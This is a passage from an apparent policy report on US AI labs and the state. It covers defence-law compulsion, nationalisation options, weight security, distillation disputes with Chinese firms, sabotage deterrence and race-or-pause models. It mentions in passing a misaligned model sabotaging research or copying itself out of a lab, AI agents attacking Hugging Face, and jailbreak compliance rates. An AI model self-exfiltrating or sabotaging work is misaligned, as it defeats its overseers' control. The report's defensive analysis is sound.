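| Public-private project | Less racing at home, less outside scrutiny | Faster if it pools chips, slower if it chooses to wait | State protection, but a single target | Very few people control the best models |
| Outright takeover | The government can order a halt, but safety staff may leave | Probably slower at first | State protection, but a single target | The executive controls the models directly |

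**The Defense Production Act**, a Korean War-era law, lets the president make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them before other work. It is unclear whether the Act could force a lab to drop its usage terms. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that it wanted the same model without some contract language.

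The government's reply is strongest when a limit exists only in a contract. Lin found that the usage policy for Claude Gov was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. An order to supply that model on new terms would need no new engineering. If the lab had trained the model to refuse, obeying would mean building a different product, and an order to do that is much harder to justify under the act. A trained-in refusal therefore helps a lab resist compulsion, but it is also what the appeals court treated as manipulation.

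The act can also serve safety. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report large training runs and the results of their safety tests, a requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. A government that wants labs to be more careful might like a power it can use quickly and without a new law. Labs and civil-liberties groups have reason to fear the same power under a president with other aims.

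**Soft nationalisation** leaves a lab in private hands while the government gains influence over it through contracts, security rules and its board. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, Convergence Analysis, 2024) argues that this is more likely than a full takeover, because it gives officials much of the control without the legal and political trouble. The government already uses some of these tools. Companies that do Top Secret work must follow its rules on staff and buildings. In 2025 it took a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving jobs abroad, and it bought about a tenth of Intel.

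The main argument for this approach is that it would improve security, since few companies can withstand a foreign intelligence service alone. But clearances would slow hiring and could shut out foreign researchers, as the June order did. The effect on safety depends on what officials ask for. They could make a contract conditional on outside testing, or on removing model refusals that annoy them, and Congress and the public may never learn of the condition. Henderson's objection to the September ruling applies here too: if refusing can get a lab designated, the lab's consent to the next condition is hardly voluntary.

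**A public-private project** would bring the leading labs together under government direction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US would start one by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could keep superintelligence secure, and that such a weapon needs a proper chain of command. He also thought that a secure American lead would leave time for safety work. A commission that advises Congress on China also recommended a project modelled on the Manhattan Project in 2024.

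Merging the labs would end the race between them and remove the antitrust obstacle to slowing down. In Gan's model, fewer racing labs meant a lower risk of catastrophe. The merged project might still hurry because of China, however, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a crash programme could provoke China into sabotage or escalation.

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson leaned against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. With several labs, a company can refuse, rivals can expose each other's failures, and customers have a choice. In a single secret project, someone who objected to a use of the model could resign, but probably couldn't tell anyone why. Anthropic's dispute produced a 59-page court order about what the government had done, whereas few outsiders would see such a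 record from a classified programme.

**An outright takeover** would give the government the weights, the chips and authority over the staff. Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, called for nationalisation in Politico in 2023 because he thought regulation couldn't control the technology. A takeover could improve safety because one owner could stop training immediately. The danger is that the government would also write the rules, judge whether it had followed them and command the army.

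A president probably couldn't seize a lab by executive order. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize steel mills without Congress's approval, even during a war. The government would also owe the owners fair compensation, and Anthropic's $900 billion valuation is roughly what the US spends on defence in a year. More importantly, the researchers would be free to leave. If the alignment team left, the government would own a powerful model with fewer people who knew how to correct it.

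### What a lab can settle beforehand

A lab should agree on usage terms with a customer before the customer builds systems around its model. The department had worked under Anthropic's limits for a long time before it demanded that Anthropic remove them, and by then its contractors had built Claude into their products. The contract should cover what happens if either side wants new terms, and give the customer a fixed period to switch. In March the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests how long that period might be.

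A rule that requires a phone call to get an exception during an operation will alarm any commander. The lab could instead grant defined exceptions in advance, or say plainly that there are none. It should also appoint one person to raise concerns about how the military uses its model, because one executive's question to a vendor became evidence against Anthropic in two courts.

A lab can address the fear of hidden changes by promising that the customer may keep a tested version for a set time, and by listing every behaviour it has deliberately changed in the next version. The list should include the refusals it trained in. These measures might not have changed the September ruling, because the majority thought training alone was enough, but they would give a cautious official a reason not to use the power the court upheld.

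A lab should have a short list of uses it will refuse whatever the consequences, and its leaders should agree on that list before anyone sets a deadline. Anthropic could hold out partly because it had given up most of its restrictions and kept two. The limit on autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Better models could make it unnecessary, so a lab with such a limit should say which test results would lead it to lift the limit. The objection to mass surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because a better model makes a better surveillance tool.

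A lab also needs to know how much of its revenue a government could threaten. Suppose 2% comes directly from the Defense Department, 8% from contractors who use its model in defence work, and 30% from those contractors' other business. A cancelled contract would cost the lab 2%. A designation like the one now in force would put 10% at risk, and a boycott like the one Hegseth announced would put 40% at risk. Even without a boycott, a designation could cost the lab some of the contractors' other business. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation didn't stop contractors from using Claude for other work. But some contractors will probably drop Anthropic entirely because they can't tell where defence work ends, according to National Law Review.

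A lab should also consider its suppliers. A lab that gets all its chips from one military contractor could lose its supply even if it sells nothing to the government. A second supplier weakens that threat, as does enough cash to operate through several months of litigation. After Anthropic sued, it waited 17 days for an injunction and more than five months for Lin's final ruling.

A lab also takes a risk when the government depends on it. A military that can't work without one lab's model will listen to that lab, but it also has a stronger reason to compel the lab. A lab that wants to remain free to refuse should therefore make itself easy to replace, for instance by using standard interfaces and helping the military keep a second supplier ready. The lab would give up some bargaining power and probably some revenue, but the government would have less reason to seize what it could buy elsewhere.

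## How can foreign states steal, copy or sabotage a lab's work?

A foreign state can steal an American lab's model weights or the research behind them, copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, or damage the lab's training runs and data centres. Theft and copying help the state catch up, while sabotage slows the lab down.

### Five levels of security

Thieves can reach a model's weights by hacking into the lab, by bribing, blackmailing or planting an employee, or through a supplier that the lab trusts. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) counted 38 such routes and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop:

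| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to weights, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
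| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, eight layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, since even the best network defences won't stop an engineer who takes a bribe.

The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that labs don't publicly state which security level they have reached. The speaker added that developers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fail level 2, but expected this to become rarer. Anthropic designed the security measures it introduced in May 2025 to stop most attackers without state backing, but did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or a state programme aimed at the company.

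RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), published in March, is a first draft of the requirements, written with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It is meant to help labs become able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, mainly to protect a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated research, which is less demanding than full automation, so labs may need level 5 well before they can reach it.

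AI is also making attackers stronger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals who used Claude to run hacking campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. In another case, a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence had AI agents rewrite its malware whenever security software detected it. Level 3 may therefore stop fewer criminals than it did when RAND defined it. None of these hackers used Anthropic's most capable models.

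### What the top levels cost

A lab pays for its own security, but most of the benefit of keeping a dangerous model away from a hostile state goes to everyone else. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, and argues that level 5 is impossible without government help.

The top levels also slow research down. Under the draft standard for level 5, only code the lab has tested and approved could run on systems with access to the weights. Critical operations would need two people, and outside data would have to wait for an automated check and a human review. The weights would have to stay in one building unless staff moved them on encrypted drives, which might rule out training a model across several sites.

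If these rules slowed a lab's research by 10%, the lab would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. If it were six months ahead of a state that might steal its weights, the rules would be commercially worthwhile only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points (1.2 / 6). A lab that also considered the danger to the public would accept them for a much smaller reduction.

Experts disagree about which security measures are worthwhile. Some told RAND that weights can't be secure unless only a few dozen people have access to them, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. If a model takes up 5,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes a day can leave the building, a thief would need 500 days to get it out over the network. But a busy service has to send out a lot of data, so a limit that low could be hard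 to work with.

A level 5 lab would therefore find it hard to sell its best model online. It could keep that model on a separate network for its own research and sell an older one, but it would lose revenue. Embedded evaluators would need vetting and have to work inside the secure area. The lab would also have more reasons to restrict what they publish.

### Insiders and foreign staff

Research secrets are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was building ties with Chinese companies.

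One response is to bar foreign nationals, as the June 2026 rule briefly did for two of Anthropic's models, but this would badly hurt AI research. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the main AI conference. Many of them may hold American citizenship, so the figure doesn't show how many people a ban would remove. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that even a US government project to build superintelligence would need many Chinese nationals.

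Screening foreign researchers loses a lab fewer people than excluding them all, but it makes mistakes. Suppose a lab has 1,000 foreign researchers, two of them spies, and its checks catch 80% of spies but wrongly flag 5% of honest people. The lab would flag about 50 innocent researchers and still have a 36% chance of missing at least one spy. Excluding all 1,000 would remove both spies, along with 998 innocent people, but a foreign service could still bribe or blackmail American staff.

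The people a lab excludes may also take their knowledge to a rival. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), but excluding them would give them a reason to leave. In the 1950s the US revoked the security clearance of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who later returned to China and led its missile programme.

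A better approach is to vet people according to what they can access. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, from basic checks to verified interviews with the person and their referees. Only people in the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they could never be there alone. The proposal leaves open whether a company can vet people well enough without the government's help. A lab can at least vet fewer people this deeply, because most staff can use a model without being able to copy its weights.

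### How theft can erase a lead

A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to run. According to RAND, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief with a stolen copy could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for what GPT-4 cost to train.

A state that steals the weights needs only chips and enough time to install the model. A six-month lead could shrink to a few weeks or less. The lab may not notice the theft, and might then spend months on safety work believing it is still ahead.

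A lab can regain its lead after a theft if it progresses faster than the thief. Suppose the thief progresses at half the lab's speed. Six months after the theft, it has made three months' worth of the lab's progress and needs another six months to reach the level the lab has already reached. But a stolen model that can do AI research would speed up the thief, and stolen research secrets would speed it up even more.

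Poor security also weakens the common argument that a careful lab must race to stay ahead of a hostile state. Suppose a lab trains a model ten months ahead of anything the state has, and the state has a 70% chance of stealing it right away. On average, the lab gains only three months of lead. If the theft succeeds, the state advances ten months and gets a model whose safeguards it can remove, and the lab may then feel that it has to go even faster.

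A lab with weak security doesn't always have to stop training models. If a rival has an equally good model and equally weak security, a state can steal that one instead. But before training a much more capable model, the lab should consider who else will soon have it.

### What US labs and officials allege about distillation

A company can distil a rival's model using only the model's answers, without breaking into its systems. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies that allegedly access American models through fake accounts and resellers.

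On February 12, 2026, OpenAI complained to a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to free-ride on American labs, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September:

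| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
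| MiniMax | 13 million | No new figure | |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns that nobody has independently verified such figures. The counts also don't show how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges to train its own models.

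Three federal agencies supported the accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation, which is not in itself illegal, to make AI cheaper for industry.

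On September 30, OpenAI said it had found more than 15,000 users involved in a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked them to Moonshot, according to iXBT's *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026). In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had also trained their latest models on answers from GPT-6 Astra. Neither company commented right away, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly at the time either, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

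China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the claims, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The charge of a double standard has some basis, since an American company, Thinking Machines, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). But Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so Thinking Machines didn't need fake accounts to use it.

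The evidence about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is particularly contested. US officials called K3 intellectual-property theft in July, and researchers objected that the officials had shown no proof, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The agencies later wrote that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 was publicly available only from June 9 to 12 and again from July 1, and researchers were already discussing K3's technical innovations by July 23. Moonshot had less than four weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and use them. It could have done so late in K3's training, but most of the work on the model must have come earlier.

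### How much of the gap does copying close?

Researchers think Chinese AI is about three to six months behind the best American models, according to Hindustan Times. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Epoch AI thought in April that distillation might let a company match a frontier model with several times less computing power. But it called the evidence patchy and doubted that the savings could make up for having a tenth of a rival's chips.

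Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges from the February figures that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model, but that the millions collected by MiniMax and Moonshot could have meaningfully improved theirs. But the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks that a computer can grade. The model has to make its own attempts, which takes chips. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) describes distilled data as mostly a starting point for this stage.

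Stopping distillation is expensive and difficult. Anthropic said in October that new measures had reduced the data copiers collected by 90 to 99%. The measures might also cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times, or $3.3 to $4.6 billion a year at its August level of sales. A 90% cut in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave 15 million, more than MiniMax's whole campaign in the February figures. Copiers can also buy logs of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder for a lab to block.

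A lab that struggles to copy one model can turn to a less protected one. Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards made Zhipu give up trying to copy its cyber skills and turn to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. So limiting access protects a lab's lead as well as preventing misuse, but the lab loses sales.

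If Chinese labs depend on American models for part of their progress, they will also slow down when American labs do. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that a lab planning a slowdown should therefore ask how the gap would change during it. Suppose Chinese labs would move at half the American pace without anything new to copy. If American labs stopped for four months and also blocked distillation, the Chinese labs would catch up by two months rather than four.

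### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat already deters any country from trying to dominate the world with AI. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other.

One argument for why states should not race to dominate through AI rests on two premises. The first is that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control and endanger everyone. The second is that AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage, and very hard to defend. A state that bids for dominance should therefore expect others to disable its project before it succeeds, and since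 each state knows this, none should try.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder with steps of increasing severity:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a lab's staff and internal messages |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly making a training run perform worse |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code or disrupting a data centre's power |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
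| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

The theory implies that a lab should put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Burying them would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the theory, the lab should also let rival states check that it isn't starting a runaway research loop, since they may attack if they can't tell. A sudden jump to fully automated AI research would be the most provocative thing it could do.

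This advice conflicts with level 5 security, because a lab that keeps foreign intelligence services out also stops them from seeing that its work is harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project's code and report only whether it complies, but they call this speculative.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

MAIM works only if states can tell how far their rivals have got. Satellites can find large data centres, but a state that only counted chips would have missed Anthropic's recent acceleration. Spies might do better, but they can also be badly wrong, as American intelligence was when it overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

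The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. But labs are automating research gradually, which makes this much harder to recognise than a nuclear launch. Even METR's staff disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, and a foreign government would usually know less. A lab could therefore approach the danger in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, or a nervous government could attack too early.

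Critics also doubt that sabotage would stay limited. Covert attacks are the least likely to start a war, but each may achieve little. Suppose one attack delays a lab by six weeks. A rival that is six months behind would need five such attacks to catch up. If each has a 20% chance of exposing the attacker, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Bombing a data centre could cause a longer delay, but the US would probably treat it as an act of war.

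Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states should agree in advance on what each step of the ladder means, and develop better cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. They also argue that the alternatives are worse, because states would break a voluntary pause that nobody could enforce, and an open bid for dominance would invite the attack that MAIM predicts. They see the standoff as temporary and expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections.

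These answers make MAIM more plausible but also less automatic, because states would have to negotiate a good deal to agree on thresholds and inspections. Part of MAIM's appeal was that it needed no lengthy treaty negotiations. Without that agreement, the threat of sabotage may still discourage an open race for dominance, but it is much less likely to stop a private lab that improves its models a little every month.

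A lab can prepare for sabotage without deciding whether the theory is right. It can keep offline copies of its weights and code, check training runs for tampering, and investigate unexplained failures before assuming a bug caused them. The same precautions help against a misaligned model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against states and against such models largely overlap.

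## Does competition with China rule out slowing down?

The US could slow its labs down by choice, without any threat of sabotage. The usual objection is that Chinese labs would carry on and catch up, and that a world in which the Chinese Communist Party had the best AI would be worse than one in which American labs had hurried.

### The argument at its strongest

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets out a careful version of the argument against slowing down. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and repress everyone else, and powerful AI could do that work instead. Military uses could follow within weeks of a new model. Firefox's developers used Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to find similar bugs and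 use them to break into computer systems.

Anthropic also makes a safety argument for a large American lead. Only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The US government's testing centre found that a DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreak, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often publish their weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. And if the two countries are nearly level, labs in both will feel more pressure to skip safety work, so a large American lead would make it easier to be careful.

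Open weights have helped defenders too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the safeguards in closed American models stopped Hugging Face's staff from using those models to fight back. The staff used an open Chinese model instead, their chief executive told the UN Security Council, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

American officials argue more simply that the US must stay ahead. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". In November he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

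Competition with China rules out a slowdown only if China is racing for the same goal, is close enough to win, wouldn't slow down in return, and would gain a great deal by coming first.

### Is China in the same race?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to beat the US to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that China doesn't publicly talk as if it were racing. They think the story of a race comes mostly from Americans, many in the tech industry, and could push China into a race it hasn't yet joined.

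However, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The Chinese state has also put tens of billions into AI and chips, though its "AI+" programme is mainly meant to spread AI through the economy.

China also controls exports of some of its own AI technology. In 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms, like the one behind TikTok, to the list of technologies that companies need a government licence to export.

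These controls are much less strict than nuclear secrecy, but they weaken the claim that China treats AI as ordinary commerce. If Beijing extended them to model weights, it could legally stop its labs from publishing dangerous ones, which would be useful if the US and China ever agreed to prevent such releases.

China's ultimate goal matters less than it seems in deciding whether to slow down. Even if Chinese labs only wanted customers, they would overtake American labs that stopped advancing for long enough. But they would have less reason to speed up in response to an American slowdown than if they were trying to take the lead.

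The estimated gap of three to six months is worryingly short, but it doesn't rule out every slowdown. If the lead is six months and Chinese labs can sustain today's American pace, American labs could go at half speed for a year before China caught up. Anthropic thinks better policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With an 18-month lead, American labs could go at half speed for three years.

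China is short of chips, so it might not keep up that pace. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, so Huawei's output is an even smaller fraction of the American total. Anthropic attributes the small gap between the best American and Chinese models to Chinese talent, distillation, and American chips that Chinese labs smuggle in or use abroad.

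People disagree about how much China would gain by coming first. Trump's slogan implies that it would gain everything. Anthropic, which is just as keen on an American lead, calls "race" a misleading word because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. It also thinks a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster. Rendall and colleagues report that security scholars disagree too. Some fear that superintelligence could locate an enemy's nuclear submarines or stop its missiles, while others expect countermeasures to work or spies to steal the advantage.

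The strongest reason to think first place matters is that recursive self-improvement could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. But self-improvement also makes haste most dangerous, because a lab could lose control of an AI that is improving itself, and which country the lab is in would then matter little.

### Can chip controls protect a lead?

If American labs slow down while China doesn't, the US can preserve its lead only by slowing China too. Its main tool is export controls on advanced chips and on the machines that make them. Under Amodei's September plan, American labs would pace themselves while the US restricted chips and chipmaking equipment, protected models from theft and cracked down on distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

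The controls used to have a large gap. A 2023 rule stopped companies from sending advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It was unclear whether this included chips that a Chinese company merely rented in a foreign data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in South-East Asia on chips they couldn't legally have bought.

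On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company from China, or any of more than 20 other restricted destinations, computing power above a set limit. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. The limit is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

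Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a middleman who trains a model and supplies it to a restricted company. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Most advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence. US-headquartered companies are exempt if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

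The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites and run separate experiments. It would have trouble using all the chips together for one large training run, because sites that share work count as linked.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises doubts about whether Commerce has the power to restrict remote access. Commerce used to say that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and it had asked Congress for a law on remote access, but it now says the 2023 rule already banned the practice. It also described the new rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests a split within the government. Data centres with large Chinese customers have a reason to sue.

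The best American chip China can buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called a second-tier chip. He said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own, and that China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The low orders are weak evidence either way, because they could mean that China doesn't need the H200 or that it is accepting slower progress now to avoid depending on the US later.

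Chinese executives provide better evidence that the controls hurt. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". There is also plenty of evidence that restricted chips still reach China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and DeepSeek reportedly trained a model on banned chips.

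The controls have probably slowed Chinese labs, but not enough to give the US a lead of a year or more. It's too early to say whether the November rule will produce a lead that large. Even if it works perfectly, Chinese labs will keep the models they have already trained, and some may find other ways to get chips.

### When would two rival states both pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a choice between racing and pausing for two states that care only about themselves. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Four variables determine the outcome:

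- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much a state loses if its rival gets superintelligence safely. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 the loser is no worse off than the winner.
- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, compared with the value of winning safely.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. When it is low, a small advantage in capability or speed nearly decides the contest.

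A state values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − W, and a catastrophe at −C. Victory carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and no chance if it paused. But racing improves the odds of winning. At σ = 0.1, a state that races beats an equally capable one that pauses 82% of the time.

Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. If its rival pauses, a state also prefers to pause when

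C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

If its rival races, the state prefers to pause only when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. When C is below 1.6, both states race. When it is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races if it doesn't. At C = 1.6, a catastrophe is worse than defeat by 1.6 times the difference between defeat and victory. A government that took human extinction seriously would surely put C above 1.6.

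Pausing becomes easier when winning matters less. At W = 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. An agreement is therefore hardest to reach in the winner-take-all case that some officials describe. Greater uncertainty also makes pausing easier, because a state gains less by racing when it can't be sure that racing will work. At σ = 0.2 and W = 1, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

The effect of a lead is less obvious. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these outcomes:

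| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both race or both pause |
| 73% (small lead) | Both race | Both race | Both pause |
| 95% (large lead) | Leader pauses, rival races | Leader pauses, rival races | Both pause |

At C = 2, a small lead is worse than none, because the state that is behind thinks it can still win by racing, and the leader does better by racing too. With a large lead, the leader is better off pausing even if its rival races. If the leader pauses and the rival races, the rival wins only 18% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 2.7%, compared with 15% if both race.

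The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses the model to criticise Amodei for expecting China to keep racing and wanting to stop it with chip controls. It argues that in the model, a rival starts to pause when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. The article is right about the rival's motives. If chip controls widen the US lead, they even make the rival harder to persuade, because the C at which it will join a pause rises from 1.6 with no lead to 3.9 with a large one. But a wider lead also makes the rival's race much less likely to succeed. The model therefore supports chip controls as a way to make it safer for the US to pause alone, but not as a way to get China to join.

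The model's assumptions favor pausing. A state that pauses can still win the contest, and if it does, its AI is perfectly safe, so the "pause" is more like slower development with flawless safety work than a halt. The model also assumes that each state chooses once, that both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and that the contest ends when one of them builds superintelligence. It leaves out elections and disputes within governments. Roussel and colleagues took the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, not from any measurement of how dangerous racing is.

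Their evidence that governments are growing more worried is also out of date. It relies heavily on open letters, summits and an order by President Biden from 2023 and 2024. Trump has since revoked that order, and he called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's September essay.

### Has Beijing refused to slow down?

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Alberto also reports that President Xi Jinping described the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook".

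These objections are to a plan that would leave China with fewer chips as well as slower progress, which hardly any country would welcome. They don't show that China would reject a slowdown on equal terms, which nobody in the US government has offered. Trump himself opposes a slowdown, and told the UN General Assembly in September that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

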